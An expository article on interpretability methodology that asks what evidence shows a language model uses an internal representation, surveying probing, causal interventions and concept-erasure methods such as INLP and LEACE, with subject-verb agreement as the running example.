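# What counts as adequate evidence that a model uses an internal representation

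## What does it mean for a model to use an internal representation?

An internal representation is a pattern inside a neural network that stands for some property of what the network is processing, such as the grammatical number of a noun, the sentiment of a review or the truth of a sentence. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain how trained networks produce their outputs, have become good at finding such patterns. But finding a pattern doesn't show that the network uses it to produce its outputs. Similarly, the wear on a car's tyres tracks how far the car has travelled, but the odometer doesn't depend on that wear. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (Hu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes how neuroscientists met the same problem earlier. They found that an object's category can be read from activity across much of the human visual system,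 but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise what they see.

### From text to activations

Today's language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector for each token. This vector is a list of 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small and 5,120 in the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The vectors pass through a stack of layers, each with two kinds of component. The first kind, attention heads, carries information between token positions. A head computes a query, a key and a value for each token. When one token's query matches another token's key, the head copies a large share of the second token's value to the first token's position. *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) gives the example "We were sitting on the river bank", in which a head can copy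 information from "river" to the position of "bank" to help determine what "bank" means. The second kind, the multilayer perceptron (MLP), consists of neurons that work on one position at a time.

An activation is the vector that the network computes at one layer and position for one input. The activations that matter most here are those of the residual stream, the running vector at each position. Every head and MLP adds its output to this vector, and later layers take their input from it. After the last layer, the network multiplies the residual stream by a fixed matrix to produce a score, or logit, for each token that could come next. The logit difference is the logit of one candidate token minus that of another.

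Nothing in the residual stream ties a meaning to a single coordinate of the vector. In an example from Solinsky and Pakhomov, a tiny network encodes "noun" as (1, 0, 0), "singular" as (0, 1, 0) and "animal" as (0, 0, 1). Changing these to (0.5, −3, 2), (1.5, 7, 4) and (6, −2.5, 1), and adjusting the weights that read them, leaves the outputs unchanged. Each property then lies along a direction that involves all three coordinates. The non-linear functions inside MLPs limit this freedom and tend to align some meanings with single neurons, but far from all. For example, one neuron in the image classifier ResNet50 responds to both lipstick and wild boars. Researchers therefore look for a direction, or for a subspace of several dimensions. If q is a vector of length one along the direction, an activation h sits at position q·h on it. Researchers hope this number is, for example, high for plural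 and low for singular.

### The keys near the cabinet

Subject-verb agreement in English is a clean test case because a present-tense verb must agree in number with the head of its subject. "The keys near the cabinet" therefore takes "are", but the nearer noun, "cabinet", is a distractor (linguists say "attractor") that could lead a model to choose "is". *Under the Hood* (2018) explains that to get the verb right, a model has to detect the subject's number, retain it across the intervening words and match the right noun to the verb. *Analysing Neural Language Models* (2019) tests all four combinations of singular and plural for the two nouns. Only the sentences where the nouns differ in number can separate a model that tracks the subject from one that uses the number of the last noun. Models do worse when a distractor intervenes, and *Disaggregation Reveals Hidden Training Dynamics* (2025)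 suggests this may mean that they rely partly on surface patterns and lack a general rule.

*The Emergence and Sparsification of a Syntactic Circuit* (2026) notes that agreement is also one of the oldest test cases in the field. If a researcher finds a direction that separates sentences about "keys" from sentences about "key", they still need to test whether the model uses that direction to choose the verb.

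*On the Similarity of Circuits across Languages* (Ferrando and Costa-jussà, 2024) traces subject-verb agreement in Google's Gemma 2B to an attention head in layer 13, which writes whether the subject is singular or plural along a single direction. A neuron in the same layer's MLP reads this direction. Its value is positive after plural subjects, which raises the scores of "are" and "were", and negative after singular subjects, which raises the scores of "is" and "has". Adding the direction found in English sentences to the head's output on Spanish sentences made the model produce plural verbs after singular subjects.

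### Harding's three criteria

Whether this counts as "using" a representation depends on what the word requires. In *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, the philosopher Jacqueline Harding (2023) proposed an experimental test for each of three conditions that many philosophers accept. She divides the network at a chosen activation into an encoder, which turns an input s into the activation h(s), and a decoder, which turns h(s) into the output. In the example, the activation could be the residual stream at "cabinet" halfway up the network, with the lower layers as the encoder and the upper layers as the decoder.

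The first requirement is that the activations carry *information* about the property. Harding measures this as mutual information, I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h), the amount by which knowing the activation h reduces uncertainty about the property Z. A probe, which is a small classifier trained to predict Z from h, gives a lower bound on this quantity because its expected loss cannot fall below the remaining uncertainty H(Z | h). A low enough probe loss therefore shows that the activations meet the requirement.

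The system must also *use* that information in performing its task. Harding tests this by intervening on the activation to make it less informative about the property without changing what else it encodes. If the output gets worse, the system was using the information. The decoder has no labelled slot for number, so nobody knows how it extracts number from h. Harding therefore requires the intervention to raise the uncertainty of every successful probe that might plausibly resemble the decoder's way of reading h. Probes for other properties must give nearly the same predictions as before.

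She gives an example of a false positive using BERT, a model that fills in blanked-out words, and the sentence "The man with the children [blank] at us". An intervention on number might stop BERT from preferring "waves" to "wave". If the intervention also scrambled BERT's record of which words depend on which, the result is a false positive, because that damage could explain the lost preference.

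The last criterion is that the activation can *misrepresent* the property, which we can test using the model's mistakes. Suppose a model continues "The keys near the cabinet" with "is". If the activation wrongly represents the subject as singular, then changing it to plural, with other properties unchanged, should make the model write "are" instead. If this doesn't change the output, the mistake arose elsewhere.

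Philosophers care about error because a state that represents whatever causes it can never be wrong, a problem that *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) traces to Jerry Fodor. On that view, a state that responds to dogs, and also to horses in poor light, represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so responding to a horse is not a mistake. Wu (2026), in *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis*, also counts the possibility of misrepresentation among the core features of the kind of representation that theories of cognition try to explain. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adopts Harding's criteria but interprets the misrepresentation criterion as the possibility of intervening on the representation. This is a weaker requirement because it no longer involves the model's actual mistakes.

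Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, rejects the misrepresentation criterion. The criterion is motivated by the idea that correct representation should explain success and misrepresentation should explain failure, but Yetman denies that either does so alone. A traveller with an accurate map of Toronto will get lost if they align its compass backwards, while a driver whose map is right only about the highways will do well on the highways. Yetman also objects to tying representation to a task. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets between any two points in the city, and a representation should likewise help explain behaviour wherever the represented property matters. Yetman requires that the state carry information the system can exploit, that exploiting it enable robust behaviour related to the property, and that the state play a part in the mechanism behind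 that behaviour.

The compass example counts against treating error as a mark of representation in general. It is a weaker objection to Harding's experiment, since a correction that restores "are" still locates the fault in that sentence. Harding offers the criteria as building blocks and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. The disagreement about tasks has a practical side, because every experiment uses some task. A result about "is" and "are" in one sentence template supports a claim only about that template until somebody tests other verbs and constructions. The Spanish result in Gemma is one such test.

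### Four claims of increasing strength

The claim that a model "has a representation of number" can mean at least four things, and researchers often treat evidence for a weaker meaning as evidence for a stronger one.

| Claim | In the example | What would make it false |
|---|---|---|
| **Encoding:** the activations encode the property | The activation after "The keys near the cabinet" allows one to predict that the subject is plural | No predictor beats guessing on new sentences, including those where the two nouns differ in number |
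| **Control:** changing the encoding can change the output | Moving the activation along the number direction turns "are" into "is" | No movement along the direction changes the verb |
| **Use:** the encoding affects the output on ordinary inputs | The positions that real sentences take along the direction make a difference to the verb | The later layers give the same verb preference whichever of those ordinary positions the activation takes |
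| **Mediation:** the network computes the answer through this variable | The network works out the subject's number, stores it along this direction and picks the verb from it | The subject's number reaches the verb by another route, or the direction carries something else, such as the number of the first noun |

A model can encode a property without using it. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) describes the simplest case, in which one part of an activation encodes the property and later layers read only the other part. Real networks can come close to this. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), probes could read nesting depth from models trained on balanced brackets, but ablating the directions the probes found had almost no effect on behaviour. Solinsky and Pakhomov found that in the small model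 Pythia-70m, more features mark plural nouns than affect the verb.

Whether a model uses information it encodes also depends on the layer. In *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026), a conversation partner's level of expertise was readable in early layers but had a causal effect on the output only past the middle of the network. Conversely, *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that swapping certain middle-layer activations in image models that count objects flipped the count, although probes recovered little about the count from those activations.

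Being able to control a model's output through a representation doesn't show that the model uses it, because an intervention can push the network into states it never reaches on its own. For example, every ordinary sentence might sit at zero along some direction, while pushing activations along it raises the score of "is". An experimenter could flip verbs with this direction, but it would explain none of the verbs the model normally produces. The size of the push therefore matters. Hao and Linzen (2023), in *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, found a number subspace in BERT and moved activations to its opposite side. At layer 8, verbs were 91.7% correct before the intervention and 84.6% incorrect after it. Predictions of words other than nouns and verbs did not get worse, whereas the same operation along a random subspace raised the model's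 perplexity on those words (a measure of how badly it predicts them) about 53-fold.

This is strong evidence of control specific to number. But the figures come from the strongest setting, which changes a coordinate from λ to −4λ, well past its mirror image at −λ. Milder settings had smaller effects of the same kind, which are more relevant to ordinary sentences. Hao and Linzen also warn that when the intervention fails, the model may still use number in a form that their method cannot find.

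Showing that a model uses a direction does not establish what the direction represents. Hu and colleagues describe this as the gap between causal relevance and causal role. In Pythia-70m, Solinsky and Pakhomov distinguish features for "plural noun", "plural main subject" and "generate a plural verb". All of these push the model towards plural verbs, but only the second represents the number of the subject. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) therefore make what a state represents depend on its place in the whole algorithm, including both what produces it and what it affects.

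Even a true mediation claim has a limited scope. Li and colleagues distinguish internal models that determine the entire output from those that determine one aspect of it. Grammatical number does not determine whether the next word is "are", "were" or "have", so a claim that a representation of number mediates the output can only concern the choice between singular and plural forms.

### Necessity and sufficiency

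Probing yields observational evidence. The experimenter runs the network, records activations and looks for correlations, without altering anything. This can establish encoding, but the stronger claims need interventions. Reports of interventions use the terms "sufficient" and "necessary", which Schiffman (2026) defines precisely in *Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores*. Let P be the operation that keeps the part of an activation h inside some subspace and discards the rest. The subspace is *sufficient* for a task if the network still performs the task when Ph replaces h. It is *necessary* if performance drops to near chance when h − Ph, the activation without that part, replaces h.

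Schiffman found a single axis that passed both tests for subject-verb agreement in each of six language models, from GPT-2 Small to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5. The score is the probability that a model favours plural verbs more after a plural subject than after a singular one, so 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. Every model scored at least 0.91 when only the axis was kept and at most 0.25 when it was removed. Reflecting activations across the axis brought every score to 0.10 or lower. In one case, the reflection cut the probability of "is" after "The key next to the cabinets" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75.

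Removing information about number should leave the model guessing, but it scored below chance, so the remaining information evidently favoured the wrong verb. Schiffman's sentences pair each subject with a distractor of the opposite number, so the remaining information plausibly still included the distractor's number.

A subspace can be sufficient without being necessary. For sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", Schiffman found a subspace of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token that could produce "Mary" by itself and that reversed the answer when flipped. Removing it left the behaviour largely intact, which suggests that the network had other ways to produce the name. A component can also be necessary without being sufficient, when the task requires it along with other components.

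Schiffman calls necessity, sufficiency and control an incomplete vocabulary for describing a mechanism. The agreement axis is an example, because a direction that represented "a plural verb comes next" would have passed all the same tests as one that represented "the subject is plural". The axis lies late in every model, and in the last layer of GPT-2 Large and Gemma-2, where the subject's number and the choice of a plural verb may no longer be separate. Steering along it also disturbed "has" and "have", which were not used to find it, so the axis is not specific to the four verb forms in the original score, but this result is consistent with both interpretations.

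## What does a successful probe show?

Probes are the standard test for encoding, the weakest of the four claims. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), work with probes flourished between 2016 and 2019 and identified many properties that researchers could read from activations, such as syntactic categories and sentence length. Researchers still disagree about what those results show about the models.

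### Training a probe

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model encodes the number of the subject in phrases like "The keys near the cabinet". They write a few thousand such phrases with different nouns and label each one y = 1 if the subject is plural and y = 0 if it is singular. They run the model on every phrase and record the activation h at the last word, at one chosen layer. They then set some of the examples aside and fit a probe to the rest. A linear probe computes

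P(y = 1 | h) = σ(w·h + b)

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. The vector w has one weight for each coordinate of h, and b is a constant. Fitting adjusts w and b to make the correct labels as probable as possible, while the model itself stays frozen. The result is a direction, w, and a threshold along it beyond which the probe predicts "plural". The probe's accuracy is the share of correct predictions on the examples that the researcher set aside.

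If a noun such as "keys" occurs in both the training and test phrases, the probe can get the test phrases right by recognising the word, so it is better to test on nouns that never occurred in training.

### Why accuracy doesn't establish use

If the probe is right 98% of the time, one possible reason is that it has learned the task itself. If the activation records which noun came first, a flexible probe can learn a list of plural nouns, even if the model never sorts nouns into singular and plural.

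The probe may also be detecting a different property that correlates with the label. In "The keys near the cabinet", the subject is also the first noun, so a probe trained to predict the subject's number could score well by detecting the first noun's number. If both nouns in each training phrase always have the same number, the probe could also score well by detecting the last noun's number. The model may use only one of these properties, or none.

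The information may also be left over from earlier layers. Each layer adds its output to the residual stream, so information present at the start tends to stay unless a later layer cancels it. For example, the embedding for "keys" already differs from the one for "key". A probe at that token's position may find the difference twenty layers later, whether or not any layer in between has used it.

### Activations cannot hold more than the input

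Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) make a more radical objection in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. Let S be the sentence, R the activations that the network computes from it and T the property. Processing a signal cannot add information about anything, so R carries at most as much information about T as S does, i.e. I(T; R) ≤ I(T; S). The reverse also holds if different sentences produce different activations. This is a mild assumption, because activations are vectors of real numbers and two sentences almost never produce exactly the same ones. In principle, one could then work out the sentence from its activations, so I(T; S) ≤ I(T; R) and the two quantities are equal.

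A perfect probe would thus do equally well on the activations and on the raw text. From its score we would learn how predictable the property is from the sentence, but nothing about the network. Pimentel and colleagues also reject the question of whether the activations encode a property or the probe has learned the task, because the two are equivalent in terms of information. They recommend always using the most accurate probe, however complex, since it gives the tightest bound on the mutual information.

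Their own experiment shows that real probes instead measure how much information a probe can learn to extract. They trained deep probes to predict parts of speech in eleven languages, using either the activations of multilingual BERT or fastText, which gives each word a single vector regardless of context. In English, the uncertainty about a word's part of speech fell from 3.61 bits to 0.39 with fastText and 0.23 with BERT. But BERT did better than fastText in only five of the languages. In Turkish, 0.36 bits of uncertainty remained with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. BERT's activations cannot contain less information than the fastText vector, because they determine which word was used, and the word determines its vector. The information was just harder to extract from BERT's activations with a limited amount of training data.

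This leaves *ease of extraction* to measure, meaning roughly how simple a probe and how few examples it takes to read a property. Pimentel and colleagues call for a rigorous definition but do not offer one. Ease of extraction is informative about the network because attention heads and MLPs begin by multiplying the residual stream by a matrix, so they can pick up a property that lies along a direction in a single step. A successful linear probe shows that later layers could easily use the property, but not that any of them does.

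### Control tasks and simpler probes

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure how much of the work a probe does by itself. For part-of-speech tagging with 45 tags, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag, which it keeps wherever it occurs. They then trained the same kind of probe to predict the random tags. Those tags have nothing to do with grammar, so the probe can only memorise them word by word. Hewitt and Liang define a probe's *selectivity* as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task. They obtained these results on the first layer of ELMo, a language model that predates BERT:

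| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| MLP, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| MLP, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large MLP could memorise almost anything, so its high accuracy on real tags is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. A smaller MLP was more selective and almost as accurate. Dropout, then the most popular way to regularise probes, did not reliably improve selectivity.

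But simple probes can miss information that a model encodes. Hewitt and Liang trained probes on ELMo's representations to predict which word each word in a sentence depends on grammatically. An MLP reached 92.3% accuracy and a simpler bilinear probe reached 89.0%, which suggests that ELMo encodes some syntax in a form that the bilinear probe cannot extract.

Pimentel and colleagues object that memorising words is part of knowing a language, so there is no reason to penalise it. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random tags dropped substantially when a random model replaced the trained one, so this accuracy depends on the model as well as the probe's own capacity. Selectivity is therefore a rough guide, though it does show when a probe is powerful enough to succeed on almost any labels. In the agreement example, testing on unseen nouns serves much the same purpose, because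 the probe has had no chance to memorise their labels.

Another reason to restrain probes is that they may otherwise find a direction that has no effect on the model's answer. *Pretty Linear Liars* (2026) trained probes to read people's birth years from Llama-2-7B, where earlier work had already found a direction that changes the model's answer. If moving activations along a probe's direction has no effect here, the probe has missed a direction that works. The paper reports that unregularised probes, which are trained without a penalty on large weights, favour features that don't change the answer.

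### Decorrelated data and untrained networks

Control tasks and simple probes don't help if the label correlates with something else in the data. That problem requires data in which the two vary independently. In *Rule vs. Consequence*, Shi (2026) asked whether models encode the difference between moral questions about rules and those about consequences. Half of the questions of each type had a permissive correct answer and half a prohibitive one, so a probe could not use the verdict to predict the type. As intended, positions along the resulting direction hardly correlated with the verdict (r = 0.025).

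The probe classified every question in the benchmark correctly. So did two classifiers that only counted words and word pairs, without using the model's activations. They could do this because the rule questions all followed one template and the consequence questions another. On 32 newly worded questions, the word-counting classifiers fell to 50% and 44% and the probe to 59%, while a list of keywords that Shi wrote by hand scored 75%. The probe got 19 of the 32 right, and random guessing would do at least that well about one time in five, so this result is weak support for Shi's conclusion that the probe detects something beyond the wording of the templates.

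Decorrelation thus removes only the confounds that the researcher has thought of. In the agreement example, mixing "The keys near the cabinet" with "The key near the cabinets" rules out a probe that detects the number of the last noun. But the subject is the first noun in both phrases, so the probe could still be detecting the number of the first noun. Ruling that out takes phrases like "Near the cabinets, the key", where the subject comes second.

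Comparing a trained network with an untrained one can help identify information that was already in the input. Hewitt and Liang fed ELMo's word vectors into a network with random weights, and a linear probe on the output tagged 96.3% of words with the correct part of speech. A linear probe on ELMo's trained second layer reached 96.6%, so probing could achieve almost the same accuracy without anything ELMo had learned about context.

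The second layer may still have learned something about parts of speech. Selectivity was 31.4 on that layer and 20.6 on the untrained network, so words were harder to identify from the trained activations, and the probe must have relied more on information other than word identity. *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (2026) also shows that training can change how easily a probe extracts information. The experimenters injected a signal into the activations of a 32-billion-parameter model and trained probes to read it. Probe accuracy was 18.3% at the start of the model's training and 76.9% after 8.4 billion tokens, although they injected the signal both times.

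*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) uses a statistical test to check whether a trained model's probe scores stand out from the scores of many randomised versions of the network. For probes that read sentiment from BERT, only the middle layers stood out. For probes that read the location of places from the small model Pythia-160m, the final layers beat the randomised networks by about 25 standard deviations. Such a result shows that training made the property easier to read, but not what the model does with it.

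The same baseline is useful beyond probing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) compared automatic interpretability scores for features in trained and randomised models, and found that the gap was narrower in the larger models.

### Moral framing in Gemma

*Decoded but Unused* (2026) compares two versions of Google's Gemma-3-4B that both encode a property, though only one appears to use it. One is the pretrained model, and the other has also had instruction tuning, the further training that turns a text predictor into an assistant. Konrad, Tanyel and Ayvaz wrote a sympathetic and a condemning account of each of 100 moral dilemmas from *Attack on Titan* and *Game of Thrones*, and gave them to both versions. They measured the model's verdict as the logit difference between "Yes" and "No".

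| | Pretrained | Instruction-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of a linear probe for framing | 92% | 96.5% |
| Change in verdict, sympathetic minus condemning | +0.04 logits (p = 0.52) | +12.18 logits (p = 0.0001) |

The probes had to classify accounts of dilemmas that were not in their training data, so they could not succeed by memorising the stories. Yet in the pretrained model the framing made no measurable difference to the verdict (95% confidence interval −0.09 to 0.16). The interval is too narrow for large shifts in opposite directions to have cancelled out.

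*Decoded but Unused* also offers a geometric explanation. The model computes the final gap between "Yes" and "No" by measuring how far the last activation lies along a fixed direction. In the pretrained model, the direction that separates the two framings is almost at right angles to that fixed direction at every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.05. In the tuned model, the cosine rises to 0.31 at layer 25. Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, cite the pretrained model as a measured example of two directions being nearly at right angles.

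This is unusually good evidence that a model doesn't use something it encodes, because Konrad and colleagues changed the whole prompt. Any representation of the framing, at any layer, could have affected the verdict, so the result doesn't depend on their having found the right direction. But it concerns only that verdict. A pretrained model continues text, and it may well use the framing to choose the tone of the next sentence. Its preference between "Yes" and "No" may also hardly respond to the story at all. A positive control, here a change to the story that does move the verdict, would rule that out.

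Most other reported gaps between what a model encodes and what it uses come from interventions along a probe's direction, and these are harder to interpret. *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) compared two models that handle both images and text, Chameleon-7B and BAGEL. Probes were at least 99.9% accurate at every layer of Chameleon and at the layers of interest in BAGEL, but intervening on the probed property had the intended selective effect only in Chameleon. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) found that directions for a concept's parent category in Qwen3 14B often predicted that category reasonably well but only weakly influenced the words the model produced.

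Such results may mean that the model does not use the property, or that it reads the property along another direction. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) found an example of the second in the language model Minerva-7B. A probe could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy. Its direction gave no control over the falsehoods the model produced, while another method of finding directions did.

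A probe can also rely on a mixture of features that the model uses and features that it doesn't. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) split the activations of Gemma-2-9B into separate features and compared those that a truth probe relied on with those that affected the output. Disabling features in both groups flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Disabling the same number of features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and disabling random ones flipped 1%. The probe's weights did not show which of its features affected the output, so finding out required an intervention. One such intervention is amnesic probing, which removes the information that a probe has found and then checks whether the model's behaviour changes.

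### Decoding the brain

Neuroscientists who train classifiers on recordings of brain activity face the same problem. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (Davies and Khakzar, 2024) describes the strong form of the assumption behind probing as the view that a model represents a property if and only if a probe can consistently predict it. The findings on the human visual system mentioned earlier count against the equivalent view of the brain.

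Neuroscientists can rarely overwrite a chosen pattern of activity in a human brain, so they often check whether the decoded information predicts behaviour. Researchers can do this with models too, for example by checking whether the probe outputs "singular" for the sentences where the model wrongly writes "is". Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026) found in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models* that the model's answers varied more between samples when a probe trained on rule-based ethics and one trained on utilitarian ethics confidently disagreed about a scenario. They acknowledge that hard scenarios could cause both the disagreement and the variation. A correlation with behaviour is better evidence than probe accuracy alone, but it cannot replace an intervention.

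### What failed probes show

A failed probe doesn't show that the information is missing. Pimentel and colleagues argue that the activations almost certainly contain any property that can be worked out from the input. A linear probe fails if the network encodes the property non-linearly. Davies and Khakzar consider this especially likely in early and middle layers, where nothing forces the network to make categories linearly separable. The probe can also fail because the researcher used too few examples or chose the wrong layer or token.

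Differences between datasets can have the same effect. Shi trained probes on three sources of moral questions and tested them on a fourth. Accuracy on one held-out source was only 51.7%, although the probe's direction was similar to the one found with all four sources (cosine 0.835). In that source, both types of question began with nearly the same words.

A probe's failure is informative when the same procedure has succeeded in a comparable case. If a linear probe can decode the subject's grammatical number at layer 10 but not at layer 20, with the same phrases and amount of training data, then number has become harder to decode linearly. The model may still use it, since later layers contain non-linear functions that can extract information a linear probe cannot.

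### When prediction is enough

Some users of probes don't need to know what the model uses. Someone who wants a warning that an answer is probably false only needs a probe that predicts false answers, whether or not the model's own computation relies on the same signal. The same is true of probes used to monitor for deception.

Such a user still needs evidence that the probe will predict accurately on the inputs it receives in practice. High accuracy on a benchmark is not enough if the probe relies on the benchmark's wording, and Xu and colleagues found that their probes partly did. When they applied probes trained on one kind of ethical scenario to another, accuracy sometimes fell close to chance while the probes' confidence stayed high, so the user can't rely on a probe's confidence to reveal such failures.

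## What does erasing or rewriting the probed information show?

A researcher can use a probe's direction to change an activation as well as to read it, which offers a way to carry out Harding's test for use. The researcher removes or reverses the property in the activation, then runs the remaining layers. It is difficult to do this without changing anything else in the activation.

### Iterative nullspace projection

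Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020), in *Null It Out*, introduced a widely used way to erase a property, called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). Suppose a linear probe for the subject's number has weights w. The probe's prediction depends on the activation h only through w·h, so the probe becomes useless if w·h is always zero. The smallest change that achieves this is the projection

Ph = h − [(w·h)/(w·w)] w

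After one probe's direction is removed from the activations, other directions may still carry information about the property. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) therefore trains a new probe on the projected activations, removes its direction too, and repeats until a new probe does no better than guessing the most common label.

For example, suppose a representation has two dimensions. The first coordinate encodes the subject's number (2 for plural, −2 for singular), and the second encodes the last noun's number (1 for plural, −1 for singular). The ideal probe for the subject's number has weights (1, 0). But if plural subjects mostly came with plural last nouns in the training data, the probe might learn w = (0.8, 0.6) instead.

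| Phrase | h | w·h | Ph |
|---|---|---|---|
| The keys near the cabinets | (2, 1) | 2.2 | (0.24, −0.32) |
| The keys near the cabinet | (2, −1) | 1.0 | (1.2, −1.6) |
| The key near the cabinets | (−2, 1) | −1.0 | (−1.2, 1.6) |
| The key near the cabinet | (−2, −1) | −2.2 | (−0.24, 0.32) |

This probe classifies all four subjects correctly, since w·h is positive for "keys" and negative for "key". Yet the projection doesn't erase the subject's number, because the first coordinate still has the right sign in every row. It also corrupts the second coordinate, whose sign now depends on the subject instead of the last noun. A second round would remove the remaining direction and move all four phrases to (0, 0). Real activations have hundreds of dimensions, so each round destroys a smaller share of the information, but the losses accumulate over many rounds.

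INLP also leaves non-linear information behind. Ravfogel and colleagues used 35 rounds of INLP to remove gender associations from word vectors. A linear classifier's accuracy at predicting gender fell from 100% to 49.3%, but a small MLP still reached 85%.

### More precise erasure

In the example, the average activation is (2, 0) for plural subjects and (−2, 0) for singular ones. Removing only the direction between these averages would erase the subject's number and leave the last noun's number intact. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) found that a single "mean projection" of this kind prevented linear classifiers from detecting gender about as well as 35 rounds of INLP did, and changed the rest of the space less.

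Another method, RLACE, trains a linear predictor to recover the property while optimizing a projection to prevent that recovery. The projection may remove only a limited number of dimensions. *Operational Abstractions of Neural Network Concepts via Topological Representations* (2026) describes this process as an adversarial game.

*LEACE* (2023) replaced this search with a formula. The paper proves that no linear predictor can beat a constant guess if, and only if, the average activation is the same for every value of the property. (This holds for the usual convex measures of error.) The method, also called LEACE, makes the averages equal while changing the activations as little as possible:

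r(h) = h − A⁺QA(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and A rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction. Q keeps only the part that correlates with the property, and A⁺ undoes the rescaling. To erase 18 part-of-speech tags from a layer of BERT, LEACE removed 17 dimensions. INLP removed 360, and a linear probe could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common one.

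LEACE's guarantee covers only linear predictors. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) warns that non-linear predictors may still recover the property, and the later layers of a transformer are non-linear. LEACE also can't separate properties that correlate in the data. If plural subjects usually come with plural last nouns, removing every linear clue to the subject's number must also alter the encoding of the last noun's number.

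### Amnesic probing on BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which linguistic properties BERT relies on to predict words. They erased one property at a time from the last layer's activations and passed the result to the part of the model that predicts the word. In the main experiment, the input included the word BERT had to predict, so its accuracy before any erasure was 94%.

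Any large change to an activation might hurt performance, so Elazar and colleagues also tested removing an equal number of random directions. If this did as much damage, they concluded there was no evidence that the model used the property. As a second control, they supplied the correct values of the erased property and retrained the output layer. If accuracy recovered, the loss of the property was enough to explain the damage.

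Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025), in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, later repeated the experiment for three of the six properties. The table combines the original INLP results with their LEACE results. All figures are percentages, and the last four columns show BERT's word-prediction accuracy.

| Property | Probe accuracy | After INLP | Random control | After LEACE | Random control |
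|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 | 86.8 | 93.7 |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 | 71.0 | 94.0 |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 | 90.2 | 94.0 |
| Type of named entity | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 | | |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 | | |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 | | |

Probes could detect phrase boundaries fairly well, but erasing this information didn't hurt BERT's performance. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries in earlier layers, which an intervention on the last layer can't show. Across the six properties, probe accuracy had almost no rank correlation with the damage from erasure (absolute value about 0.09, p = 0.87).

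This correlation is weaker evidence than it seems, because it covers only six properties and their raw accuracies are hard to compare. Always guessing the most common label scores 86% for named entities but only 11% for dependencies. If we rank the properties by how far the probe beats that guess, the rank correlation with the damage is 0.77. The phrase boundary result is better evidence that BERT can encode a property without needing it at a given layer.

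The size of the effect depends heavily on the erasure method. To erase dependency information, Elazar and colleagues removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and accuracy fell by 87 points, whereas with LEACE it fell by 7. When Dobrzeniecka and colleagues reran INLP, removing random directions did more damage than removing the targeted ones for two of the three properties. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal always did more damage.

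The erasure method also affects where a property seems to matter. In the *LEACE* rerun, erasing part of speech had the largest effect at layer 11, whereas with INLP the peak was at layer 6. The paper also erased part of speech from every layer of larger models. In LLaMA-7B, this raised the prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while erasing random subspaces left it at 0.69. A less precise method raised the loss to 3.24. These experiments all indicate that the models use information about parts of speech, but they give different estimates of how much.

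### The objection from collateral damage

Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022) argue in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection* that we should expect tilted probes like the one in the example. Even when a probe could be perfectly accurate using only the property's own features, it can widen its margin (the gap between the two classes) by giving some weight to a correlated feature that also separates the hardest training examples. They prove that a probe trained to maximise the margin will do this. Projecting along the probe's direction then mixes the two features, and repeating the projection enough times can destroy both.

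To test this, Kumar and colleagues trained classifiers that did *not* use a given property. One classifier predicted whether one sentence contradicts another. Contradictions often contain words like "nobody" and "never", so they kept the presence of such words constant in the training data, where it therefore could not help predict the label. Erasing information about whether a sentence contains a negation word should then have made no difference. But whenever negation and contradiction correlated in the data used for INLP, the classifier's accuracy fell to chance. Someone using amnesic probing would have wrongly concluded that the classifier relied on negation.

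Erasing a property can also remove other information the task needs. Removing random directions is a poor control for this problem, because random directions rarely coincide with those the task needs. Restoring the correct labels for the erased property is a better control. For example, if erasing whether a sentence contains "never" also removed information about contradiction, restoring the "never" labels would not fully replace what was lost.

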